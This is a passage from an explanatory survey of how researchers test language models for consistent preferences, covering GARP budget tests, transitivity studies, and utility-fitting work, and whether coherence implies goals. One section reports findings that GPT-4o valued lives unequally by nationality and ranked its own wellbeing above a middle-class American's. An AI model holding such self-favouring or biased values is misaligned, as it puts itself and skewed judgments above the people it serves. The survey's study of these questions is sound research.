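In most budget experiments with people, participants remember the earlier rounds. A language model sees them only if the researcher includes them in the prompt. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. In the multi-turn format, the model answers one question at a time and can see the earlier questions and answers. In the single-turn format, the model answers all 25 questions together from one prompt. A third possibility is to start a new conversation for every question.

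If a model answers every round of a test in the same conversation, it can copy its earlier answers. Suppose it picks a split at random in the first round, such as spending 70% of its budget on the first good, and repeats that split in every later round. A utility function will fit all of its choices, even though the first was arbitrary. Dan Ariely and co-authors found a similar pattern in people and called it coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant number could shift what their subjects were willing to pay, but the subjects then responded sensibly to differences in quantity and quality. A high score from a single conversation may therefore show that the model is good at continuing a pattern, and it could start a different pattern in a new conversation.

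Shared context can also create violations if a model changes its approach partway through. In the experiment with supermarket customers, the average CCEI was 0.967 for the first 11 rounds and 0.981 for the last 11. The customers' preferences also differed between the two halves, which lowered their scores for the full set.

When the model makes each choice in a separate conversation, any consistency has to come from the model itself and the instructions common to every prompt. Separate conversations also meet Andrews's condition that each choice depend only on its own prices and budget. This is the stricter test, though it may not be the more relevant one for an assistant that will do all its work in one long conversation.

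### Randomness and missing answers

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which one it selects. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable continuation, so it gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, and repeating a question adds almost no information. Temperature 0 can also hide indecision. A model that gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49% looks decisive at temperature 0 but almost evenly divided at temperature 1.

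Researchers have not settled on a standard temperature. Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments on language models and found that three used a temperature of 0, five used 1, one used 0.7 and two tried several values. Researchers can't set the temperature of some models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), a study of simulated auctions, notes that the temperature setting in OpenAI's interface has no effect on gpt-5-mini.

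Setting a limit on how long a model reasons before answering may also fail to control how long it reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) requested three limits from GPT-5.1, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), and the model used about 117 tokens every time. Another model, R1, exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its calls. Comparing scores by the requested limit would therefore not show how they vary with the amount of reasoning.

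Some answers are unusable because the model refuses, ignores the required format, or spends more points than it has. Wang, Yao and colleagues discarded such answers and kept asking until they had 25 valid ones per session. Their models rarely gave invalid answers, so this made little difference. But when invalid answers are common, replacing them can hide failures, especially if the invalid answers cluster on the problems that are hardest for the model. Long reasoning can also leave too little space for the visible answer, so the bias experiment with GPT-5.1 and R1 reserved extra space. Only four of the twelve published experiments reported the proportion of invalid answers.

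Unspent money can hide an inconsistency, because researchers usually treat the cost of the chosen bundle as the budget. Suppose a model has 10 to spend each time. At prices (1, 2) it buys (2, 2), which costs 6, and at prices (2, 1) it buys (3, 2), which costs 8. If the researcher records budgets of 6 and 8, the purchases are consistent, because (3, 2) would have cost 7 the first time, more than the recorded budget. With the true budget of 10, they violate GARP, because each time the model could have bought the other bundle for less than 10. Recording the true budget fixes the problem only if leftover money is worthless to the model. If the model might reasonably treat that money as savings, the researcher should either explain in the prompt what happens to it or count it as another good.

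### Whose preferences are these?

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* told GPT-3.5 that it was a human decision maker and should choose what it liked most. The choices alone can't show whether the resulting score describes GPT-3.5's own preferences, if it has any, or the preferences it attributes to a typical person.

Andrews recommends assigning the model one role per batch of questions and testing for consistency within each batch. An economist and a biotechnologist may want different things, so pooling their answers could produce a violation even if the model plays both roles perfectly. It is less clear whether a persona affects consistency within its own batch. Wang, Yao and colleagues found no effect from any of the personas they tried, while Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles made GARP violations more common.

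The question gets harder when a model chooses on behalf of a user. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an assistant that may misread the list of available options, and separates three properties: whether the assistant recommends only available options, whether it follows the user's preferences, and whether its recommendations are consistent with one another. A GARP test tests only the third. An assistant that always booked the most expensive flight would pass, regardless of what the traveller wanted.

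To compare the assistant's choices with the user's preferences, a tester must know those preferences, and users may not describe them well. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through examples of their choices than through written instructions. When the two methods disagree, it isn't obvious which represents what the person wants.

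An assistant might also follow the user's preferences on some occasions and its own on others. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) models this as a mixture in which the assistant chooses as the user would with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows its own preferences. Here $\alpha$ is the degree of compliance, not the position bias. The user's preferences and the assistant's each give every option a positive weight, and a choice based on either set picks an option with probability proportional to its weight in that set.

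Suppose the user gives options A, B and C weights of 8, 1 and 1, and the assistant's own weights are 1, 1 and 8. Each set of weights determines half of the assistant's choices, with options picked in proportion to their weights. When only A and B are available, the assistant picks A about 2.3 times as often as B. When C is also available, it picks A 4.5 times as often as B. The ratio changes because the assistant's own preferences now mostly lead it to C, so the remaining choices between A and B mostly reflect the user's preferences. A single set of weights would give the same ratio in both cases, so within this model, a shift in the ratio is evidence that the choices reflect two different sets of preferences.

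If the researcher also has a record of the user's own choices, they can recover the degree of compliance and both sets of weights from the shift. If they have only the assistant's choices, and there are at least four options, they can almost always recover the two sets of weights but can't tell which belongs to the user. An assistant that follows the user 70% of the time produces the same data as one that follows the user 30% of the time with the two sets of weights swapped.

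### When the same question gets different answers

GARP applies to a fixed record of choices, but a model sampled at a temperature above 0 could have produced many different records. Whether it passes therefore depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose that, at each of the two sets of prices in the opening example, a model has a 2% chance of giving an answer in the overlapping third. With one question at each set of prices, it fails one time in 2,500. With a hundred at each, the same model fails about three times out of four. A researcher therefore needs to estimate the model's probabilities instead of checking whether a violation ever occurred.

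One way to do this is with a random-utility model, in which the chooser draws a utility function at random each time and maximizes it. In the opening example, no single utility function can lead to a purchase in the overlapping third at both sets of prices, apart from exact ties. Each function can therefore contribute to the frequency of such purchases at no more than one of the two sets of prices, so the two frequencies can't add up to more than 1.

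Suppose that, in separate conversations, a model gives answers in the overlapping third 60 times out of 100 at the first prices and 55 times out of 100 at the second. If the true probabilities added up to exactly 1, chance would produce a total as high as the observed 1.15 only about one time in sixty, so this result is fairly strong evidence against any random-utility model. Tests for larger sets of budgets use the same logic but have more conditions. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* develops tests for finite data that treat individual answers as random, and *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) extends a deterministic test of consumers' preferences over prices to a version of random utility.

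Passing a random-utility test is weak evidence of stable preferences, however. The uniformly random chooser, with frequencies of 1/3 and 1/3, passes easily, and so can a model whose preferences change with every answer.

Another approach is to fit one set of preferences and allow for noise around it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for the probability of each possible fact and for its decision. They then estimate which costs for different errors best explain its decisions. This separates mistaken beliefs from unusual preferences but, unlike GARP, requires assumptions about the form of the costs and the noise.

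Combining sessions raises a similar problem. Suppose a model always spends 80% of its money on the first good in one session and always 20% in another. Each session satisfies GARP. But with 10 to spend, the first session includes a purchase of (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), and the second includes (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). These are the two contradictory purchases from the introduction, and the pooled record has a CCEI of 0.8. A researcher who only averaged the sessions' separate scores would report perfect consistency.

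Pooling two sets of choices can lower the consistency score even when preferences are the same in both, because a longer record has more chances to contain inconsistent choices. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* corrects for this when comparing shoppers' purchases in different seasons. It measures how far the CCEI falls when two seasons are combined, then repeats the calculation after dividing the same purchases into two groups at random. Combining spring and autumn lowered the CCEI by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.009 for the random groups, a small but statistically significant difference. The same comparison would work for a model's choices in two sessions or under two prompt wordings.

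### Does a score carry over to other tasks?

A person's consistency in one setting poorly predicts their consistency in another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* compared 1,055 people's experimental choices between risky assets to two years of their supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables. The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings (0.941 and 0.946), but the correlation between people's scores was close to zero. The result was the same with the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices. By the permutation test, 77% of participants were approximate utility maximizers in the experiment, but only 23% were in their supermarket purchases. Those who qualified in the experiment were no more likely than the others to qualify in the supermarket.

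Part of the gap may come from measurement, because the researchers had to reconstruct supermarket budgets from receipts, and tastes for food change with the seasons. But scores also varied between tasks in the laboratory. In a second experiment, 302 people divided money between risky assets, between themselves and another person, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

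Even those correlations may be partly due to the similar screens. Among people who chose near the middle on the risk task when the prices were close, 45% did the same when sharing money, compared with 20% of others. The researchers suspect that people used the same rule of thumb on problems that looked alike. This matters for language models because *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* used nearly the same prompt, with 100 points to divide, for all four kinds of decision it tested. High scores on all four are therefore weaker evidence of general consistency than they would be if the questions had looked different.

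Repeating a test doesn't always rank people in the same order. Felix Nitsch and co-authors reported in 2022 that common measures of individual rationality had moderate to poor reliability, which they attributed mainly to small differences between people rather than large measurement errors. The same could easily happen with language models. If every model in a comparison has a CCEI between 0.99 and 1, a few unusual samples can change their order.

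The human results imply that a researcher can't infer a model's consistency in, say, managing a company's purchasing from its answers about two imaginary assets. They don't imply that a model with a high score on one task will have a low score on another, because they concern rankings. The supermarket customers could all have been fairly consistent in every setting and still have ranked differently from one setting to the next. A CCEI of 0.99 applies to a model given a particular task, wording, role and sampling method, and only further tests can show which of these could change without changing the score.

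## What have tests on language models found?

The first GARP test of a language model found that it chose more consistently than people, but only when the problems were presented in one way. The test, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. Each run had 25 budget problems, and in each problem the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The researchers did 100 runs for each of four kinds of decision, for a total of 10,000 choices. In the risk problems, the goods were two assets with uncertain payoffs; in the time problems, a payment today and one in a month; in the social problems, a payment to the chooser and one to a stranger; and in the food problems, meat and tomatoes.

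The researchers then tried two variations. One kept the same budgets but restated the prices, and the other replaced the budget line with a list of 11 options. They also ran the experiment on 347 people from a representative American sample, each of whom saw one of the three versions.

| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 runs that satisfied GARP, out of 100 | 95 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
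| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mean CCEI, people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5, restated prices | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5, 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, even the runs that violated GARP came close to satisfying it. For example, 19 of the 100 social runs failed, but the average score over all 100 was 0.997, so those 19 must have averaged about 0.98. The test also had high power, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP on these budgets. GPT-3.5 was also more consistent than the human participants on the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices.

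A chooser can pass the test by ignoring prices, for instance by always buying only meat. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the goods' relative price and the relative quantities bought. It is −1 if the chooser always buys relatively less of a good as its relative price rises. GPT-3.5 averaged between −0.95 and −0.99 in the four domains, while people averaged between −0.67 and −0.83. The half-and-half program from the introduction would score −1, so this check doesn't rule out a simple rule of thumb. But the preferences that the researchers fitted to the choices suggest that GPT-3.5, unlike that program, shifted its spending slightly towards the cheaper good.

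GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the average human participant, but the comparison doesn't show that it was more consistent than the most consistent participants. All 100 runs came from the same model at temperature 0, while the human average covers many people, some careful and some not.

Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 barely changed the scores, but the researchers excluded unusable answers, whose share rose to 4.7% and 9.8%. Telling the model to act as a young child, an elderly person, or someone with only an elementary education made no difference either. By contrast, Wen (2025), cited by Andrews, found that expert roles made violations more common. Expert roles may have an effect when age and gender don't because they can suggest a way of reasoning about the problem as well as an identity.

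### The same budgets in a different format

Stating prices as points per unit instead of units per point should make no difference to a chooser with stable preferences. In the social problems, this change alone reduced GPT-3.5's average CCEI from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88 of the 100 runs scored below 0.9. People's consistency also fell in both variations, but by less than GPT-3.5's.

The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text. It may have leaned towards an even split when prices were stated in an unfamiliar way. When given a list, it may have treated the choice as all or nothing and picked the first or last option.

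None of these habits alone can explain the low scores, because a chooser who sticks to any one of them satisfies GARP, as the half-and-half program does. The model must have mixed several habits or misread some prices.

With restated prices, the correlation between a good's relative price and the relative amount GPT-3.5 bought averaged −0.05 in the risk problems and +0.27 in the social problems. The positive correlation means that the model tended to buy relatively more of a good when it was relatively expensive. It would do this if it sometimes mistook the cost of a unit for the number of units it could buy. In the list version, the model spent everything on one good, choosing an option at one end of the list, much more often than before. Switching between the two ends for reasons unrelated to price would produce violations.

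The near-perfect scores depended on a familiar format, and we can't tell from the drop in scores whether the model's preferences changed or only its interpretation of the question. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its scores aren't a good guide to how current models would do.

### Moral questions with a budget

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, ran a GARP test on 39 models in October 2024, using his survey method for choosers with an ideal point. In the survey, each model rates its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. The statements are that it is morally acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, to let machines make morally significant decisions if they are more efficient, to use personal data without consent for society's benefit, to put a few people at some risk to save many, and to restrict individual autonomy for the general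 welfare.

In the first round, the model could give any answers it liked. Each of the next 160 rounds started from a corner, a set of extreme answers such as (5, 0, 5, 5, 5), and the model had to spend a budget of exactly 12 on moving away from it. Moving by one point cost 1 on four of the questions and 2 on the fifth, so moving further on one question left less for the others. There are 32 corners, and each appeared with five different price lists.

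Seror gave the models 100 randomly drawn sets of answers that each cost 12 and asked them to pick one, so that they wouldn't have to do the arithmetic, which language models often get wrong. But the list may not include the answers a consistent chooser wants, so even a consistent chooser can violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the simulated choosers scored at least as high.

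Seven models passed at this level, and two of them, Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, also passed at the 1% level. Seror gives individual results for 37 of the models:

| Provider | Models | Passed at 5% | Range of CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1 | 0.187–0.417 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 0.167–0.400 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1 | 0.200–0.400 |
| Llama (including Qwen, Gemma and one Mixtral model) | 11 | 3 | 0.167–0.389 |
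| Mistral | 8 | 1 | 0.231–0.385 |

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed. Seven passed, which is more than luck would usually produce, so at least some of the models probably weren't choosing at random. One or two of the seven may still have passed by luck, and nobody can tell which. Passing wasn't related to a model's size or reputation. Llama 3.2 1B passed, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B didn't. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest score and another had one of the lowest.

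The best score, 0.417, is far below GPT-3.5's scores on its budget problems, but the two tests are too different to compare directly. Seror's has five questions instead of two goods, many more rounds, and lists that may leave out the best answer, which is why he treats his scores as lower bounds. Still, none of the listed models, including the seven that passed, gave answers that fit a single utility function.

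The scores also depend on each model answering the first round sincerely, because Seror takes that answer as its ideal. Suppose a model's true ideal is the middle of every scale. The middle costs 2.5 × 6, or 15, from any corner, so it is always slightly beyond the budget of 12. But if the model answers 0 to everything in the first round, as Llama 3.2 1B did, its supposed ideal costs nothing in rounds that start from the all-zero corner. Seror keeps the supposed ideal out of reach in those rounds by measuring costs from the opposite corner. An answer that cost 12 from the first corner then costs 18, while the middle still costs 15. The test therefore counts the model as preferring its answer to the middle, even though the middle is its true ideal. Llama 3.2 1B passed anyway, but an insincere first answer could have lowered other models' scores.

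Seror also estimated the ideal answers of the seven models that passed, and all fell near the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06. He describes this as a high degree of uniformity in moral reasoning. However, the 32 corners balance one another, so a model choosing at random would also appear to have an ideal near 2.5 on every question. Since the seven models were only somewhat more consistent than random choosers, part of their agreement may come from the design of the survey. Several models did choose arbitrarily. Some picked Option 1 in every round, and one Mistral model added that its answer was "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences".

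He also tested whether different models' answers were consistent with each other by repeatedly pooling 20 answers from each of the seven models and sorting the models into jointly consistent groups. Each pair of models ended up in the same group between 24% and 48% of the time. The groups had to satisfy GARP only at an efficiency level of 0.333, so two models in the same group can still disagree a great deal. At that level, an alternative counts only if it cost no more than a third as much as the model's choice.

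### Choosing between two options

Other researchers leave out prices and ask a model to choose between two options at a time. They test transitivity, which requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each choice reveals only how those two options compare, whereas in a GARP test, researchers use prices to infer that the chosen bundle was better than everything cheaper, including bundles the chooser never considered. But the options in pairwise tests can be much more varied, because they don't need prices or quantities.

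A language model may choose A over B eight times out of ten, so these researchers usually work with probabilities. They report how often cycles occur, or how well a statistical model of noisy preferences predicts the choices. Neither figure can be converted into a CCEI.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on gambles. Five were base models, which continue a text, and five were chat models, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. Some of the gambles came from an experiment on people that Amos Tversky published in 1969. In one set, the first gamble offers a 7/24 chance of $5, and each of the next four raises the chance by 1/24 and lowers the prize by 25 cents. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will prefer each gamble to the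 next, because the prize is bigger. If the same person chooses the last gamble over the first because its odds are much better, their choices form a cycle.

The models saw every pair in both orders, with ten random seeds and six ways of writing the numbers, for a total of 60,000 choices. They had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first.

Song and colleagues used two definitions of transitivity for choices that vary. Write $P_{AB}$ for the probability of choosing A over B. The first definition, weak stochastic transitivity, applies the ordinary rule to majorities. If $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are both at least 1/2, then $P_{AC}$ must be too. The second assumes that the model draws a complete ranking at random before each choice, much like the random-utility chooser in the previous section. This requires

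$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1.$$

For example, suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The majorities are transitive, so these choices satisfy the first definition. But if 90% of the rankings put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% must do both and therefore put A above C. The observed 60% is too low, so the choices violate the second definition.

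For each language model, set of gambles and way of writing the numbers, the researchers compared how well each definition explained the choices with how well an unrestricted model did. They counted a violation when the unrestricted model explained the choices at least about three times better. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons were violations, ten of them under the second definition. All 11 involved chat models, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. The format mattered here too, since six of the 11 occurred when the probabilities were percentages and the prizes had dollar signs.

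Song and colleagues conclude that the models generally satisfied transitivity. But a model that chose between options at random would also satisfy it, because all its choice probabilities would be 1/2. Its choices would also tend to support the second definition over the first, since probabilities of 1/2 are well inside the range that the second allows and right at the edge of what the first allows. The researchers found this pattern in the base models, so those models may have had no preferences about the gambles. All the violations came from the chat models, perhaps because only they had preferences definite enough to conflict.

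### One ranking for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer. The answers had no consequences, and the researchers themselves call these stated preferences. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

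To summarize the answers, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$ that describes how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The formula always makes the outcome with the higher average the more likely choice, so it can't reproduce a cycle of majority preferences. If a model's preferences contain many cycles, the formula will predict many of its choices wrongly.

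More capable models had fewer cycles. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided every comparison. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues conclude from this that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense" and become more coherent with scale.

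These models would still fail an exact test. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a cycle rate of half a percent implies about 100,000 cycles. The claim is only that one ranking explains nearly all the choices.

The researchers found similar trends in other properties of the fitted utilities. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible results, including when the gamble was an uncertain event, such as an election, and the model had to judge the probabilities itself. The utility larger models gave a situation was also more in line with the utilities of its likely outcomes. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple statistical models could also predict the utilities from the language models'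 internal activity, more accurately for larger models.

A model's preferences can be consistent and still be alarming. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

### What happens when an option improves slightly

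Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy a test of coherence. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They tested this on outcomes from *Utility Engineering* by making one feature of an outcome better or worse in steps.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 expanded each outcome into a ladder of seven versions, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. For example, a ladder about a recession could range from a very deep recession to a very mild one. Human reviewers identified 35 ladders that needed revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether the steps were in a clear order, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

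The models compared every step of a ladder with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls as the ladder statement improves. Here are the results for the six models that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
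|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average score across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Reasoning made five of the six models in the table more consistent, but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 without it. Opus 4.6 scored highest, although it may have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders.

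The models took the steps into account. Ajayi and colleagues found that knowing the step helped predict choices they had held back from the analysis. When they also asked the models to compare the steps of each ladder with one another, the models picked the better version 97% of the time on average.

This last result is the best evidence that the reversals are real inconsistencies. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 99% of these direct comparisons right. There were 42 comparisons for each of the 100 ladders, so it made about 42 mistakes in 4,200, and at most about 42 ladders contained one. But nearly 59% of its curves had a reversal, so at least a sixth of all its curves must have had one even though GPT-5.4 had put that ladder in perfect order. In those cases, it picked the better version in a direct comparison but chose it less often than the worse version when each was compared with something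 else.

The pass rates make reversals seem more common than they are, however. A curve has six steps and fails if any of them goes down, even from 0.50 to 0.48. If reversals were equally likely at every step and independent of one another, an average pass rate of 59.5% would mean a reversal at about one step in twelve. The lowest pass rate, 10.1%, belongs to the base version of GLM-4.5, which the researchers scored from the probabilities it assigned to the answers instead of from repeated choices. If those probabilities went straight into the curves, dips too small to show up in 20 yes-or-no trials could have made them fail. Smoothed curves that never fall fitted the base model's win rates about as well as they fitted any other model's.

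The measure can also overstate coherence, because a flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58% of all its curves showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. In some of these, the outside statement may have been so much better or worse that the step made no difference. Passing is reasonable in such cases, but it is weak evidence that the model's values are coherent.

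Ajayi and colleagues also report large differences between topics. Models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion and most consistent about life and species. They attribute this to disagreement in the training data, which is plausible, but religion had only one ladder, personal freedom had three, and life and species had four, so a single badly written ladder could account for much of the difference.

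### Does coherence grow with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues find that coherence increases with scale, while Ajayi and colleagues find no such pattern. They disagree partly because they count different things as incoherence. Suppose a model chooses step 4 of a ladder over some outside statement 90% of the time, and step 5 over the same statement 80% of the time. This is a reversal, so the curve fails. But there is no cycle, because the model usually prefers both steps to the statement. A cycle would require the model to usually choose the statement over step 5. A model can therefore have many reversals and hardly any cycles.

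The two designs also test different kinds of comparison. If we choose three outcomes at random from a ranking of 500, neighbouring ones are about 125 places apart on average, so most of these comparisons should be easy for a model with even a rough sense of which outcomes are better. Counting cycles among them can show whether a model has such a sense across many subjects, but it will rarely detect confusion between similar outcomes. Ladders can detect this confusion because they are made of similar outcomes. But they can't show whether a model ranks unrelated outcomes consistently with one another, because each curve compares a single ladder with a single statement.

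A single ranking with some noise in it doesn't seem to explain both results. Noise would explain mistakes between similar outcomes and few mistakes between distant ones. But if the utility of each step fluctuated a lot, GPT-5.4 would also have made many mistakes when it compared the steps directly, and it made very few. Its choices seem to depend partly on which two statements it is comparing. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to the wording. If so, a single utility function can predict most of a model's choices but doesn't fully describe how the model makes them.

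The evidence about scale itself is weaker than either conclusion suggests. Mazeika and colleagues compared models across a wide range of ability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Very weak models may misunderstand the question or answer almost at random, which would produce preference cycles whatever their values. Some of the improvement with scale could therefore come from models getting better at reading and answering questions.

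Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of only one recent model, GPT-5.4, and the middle size was the most consistent both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation, so a small model may get some of its consistency from a large one. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effect of size hard to isolate, and speculate that distillation may even make the smaller model more coherent than the larger one.

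These studies support the claim that capable models have fewer cycles than very weak ones, but they don't show that coherence keeps rising as already capable models get larger. Researchers could test this by running both measures on the same models, ideally ones that differ in size but were trained on the same data without distillation.

| Study | Models | Choice format | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
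| *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 25 two-good budgets, 100 runs in each of four domains | GARP and CCEI | GARP satisfied in 81–95% of runs; mean CCEI 0.997–0.999, falling to 0.698–0.908 in other formats |
| Seror | 39 models from 2024 or earlier | 160 rounds of a five-question moral survey, 100 options each | CCEI compared with random choosers | 7 models passed at the 5% level |
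| Song and colleagues | 10 Llama 2 and Llama 3 models | Pairs of gambles | Two probabilistic definitions of transitivity | 11 violations in 600 comparisons, all in chat models |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models | Pairs from 500 outcomes | Cycle rate and fit of a noisy utility model | Cycles below 1% in the largest models; better fit in larger models |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 16 configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 seven-step ladders against 30 statements | Share of win-rate curves that never fall | 10.1–80.1%, with no steady rise with size |

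## What does passing show about goal-directedness?

Passing a GARP test doesn't show that a language model has goals, even if almost every random chooser fails the test. When the model's choices satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function rationalizes them, but it doesn't show that the model is trying to maximize that function or pursuing any other goal.

The theorem never identifies a single function. Several functions can fit the same purchases, as with the shopper who bought (6, 2) and (2, 6), and we can't tell from the purchases which of them, if any, describes what the chooser is pursuing.

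A more serious problem is that the function may have nothing to do with how the chooser made its choices, as with the half-and-half program. Goal-directedness in Grace's sense means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, so calling an agent goal-directed is a claim about why it acts as it does. A record of purchases doesn't show what the purchases led to, or whether the chooser would have acted differently if they had led to something else.

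### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a general version of this objection. Take any agent, and suppose we know what it would do in every possible situation. Let $h$ be the history so far, including everything the agent has observed and done, and let $a$ be its next action. Now define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

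The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can beat that. So a robot that does nothing except twitch is a perfect utility maximizer. (Strictly, the score should stay at zero for good once the agent does anything else. Otherwise, a robot whose twitching gets it switched off after ten steps could score more by holding still once and surviving for a hundred.)

Nobody would call this robot goal-directed, because it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible and would do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. Shah concludes that we can't infer that an AI system has goals just because some utility function describes its behaviour. He leaves open whether AI systems will have goals for other reasons, such as people choosing to build them that way. Grace accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely.

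A reply to *There are no coherence theorems* draws the same line. It holds that anyone who argues for AI risk from coherence must argue separately that the AI will be goal-directed, and that there are plausible arguments for this which don't depend on coherence. (The essay itself makes a different objection, about agents with incomplete preferences.)

### Why this doesn't make GARP empty

If Shah's construction worked on a GARP test, every record would pass. For example, the chooser from earlier bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Both purchases maximize a function that assigns 1 to "buying (2, 4) when the prices are (1, 2)", 1 to "buying (4, 2) when the prices are (2, 1)", and 0 to everything else.

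GARP doesn't allow this function, because it depends on the prices. In the test, the options are bundles, and (4, 2) is the same option whatever it costs, so a function that rationalizes the record has to give it the same utility both times. The test also assumes non-satiation, which rules out the function that gives every bundle the same score. Finally, the test compares choices from different budgets. A single purchase can't violate GARP, but each new budget gives the chooser another chance to contradict an earlier choice.

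Together, these requirements excluded nearly all the simulated random choosers on the budgets that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, so not every behaviour satisfies them.

Shah has accepted a similar point. In a discussion below *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, John Wentworth objected that it was misleading to say that all behaviour maximizes utility. He argued that this is true only if we use a trivial notion of outcomes, and that describing behaviour this way works less well once we specify what a system would have done in other circumstances, which we often can. Shah agreed that saying a system maximizes utility has content when we know this counterfactual behaviour. He said that he had been criticizing a much more abstract argument, which infers that a system is dangerous from its intelligence alone. For a particular system, such as Wentworth's example of a bacterium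 looking for food, it may be easy to say what its options and resources are, and then we can learn something from coherence.

Considering counterfactual behaviour isn't quite enough to give content to the claim that an agent maximises utility, because Shah's utility function covers every possible history and so also fits everything the agent would have done in other circumstances. The same outcomes must also recur in different circumstances and be required to keep the same utility. A GARP test meets both conditions.

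The assumptions of a consistency test can hold better for a language model than for a person, whose hunger or mood may change between purchases. Asking a model each question in a new conversation is close to asking what the same chooser would have done at different prices.

### Snapshots and histories

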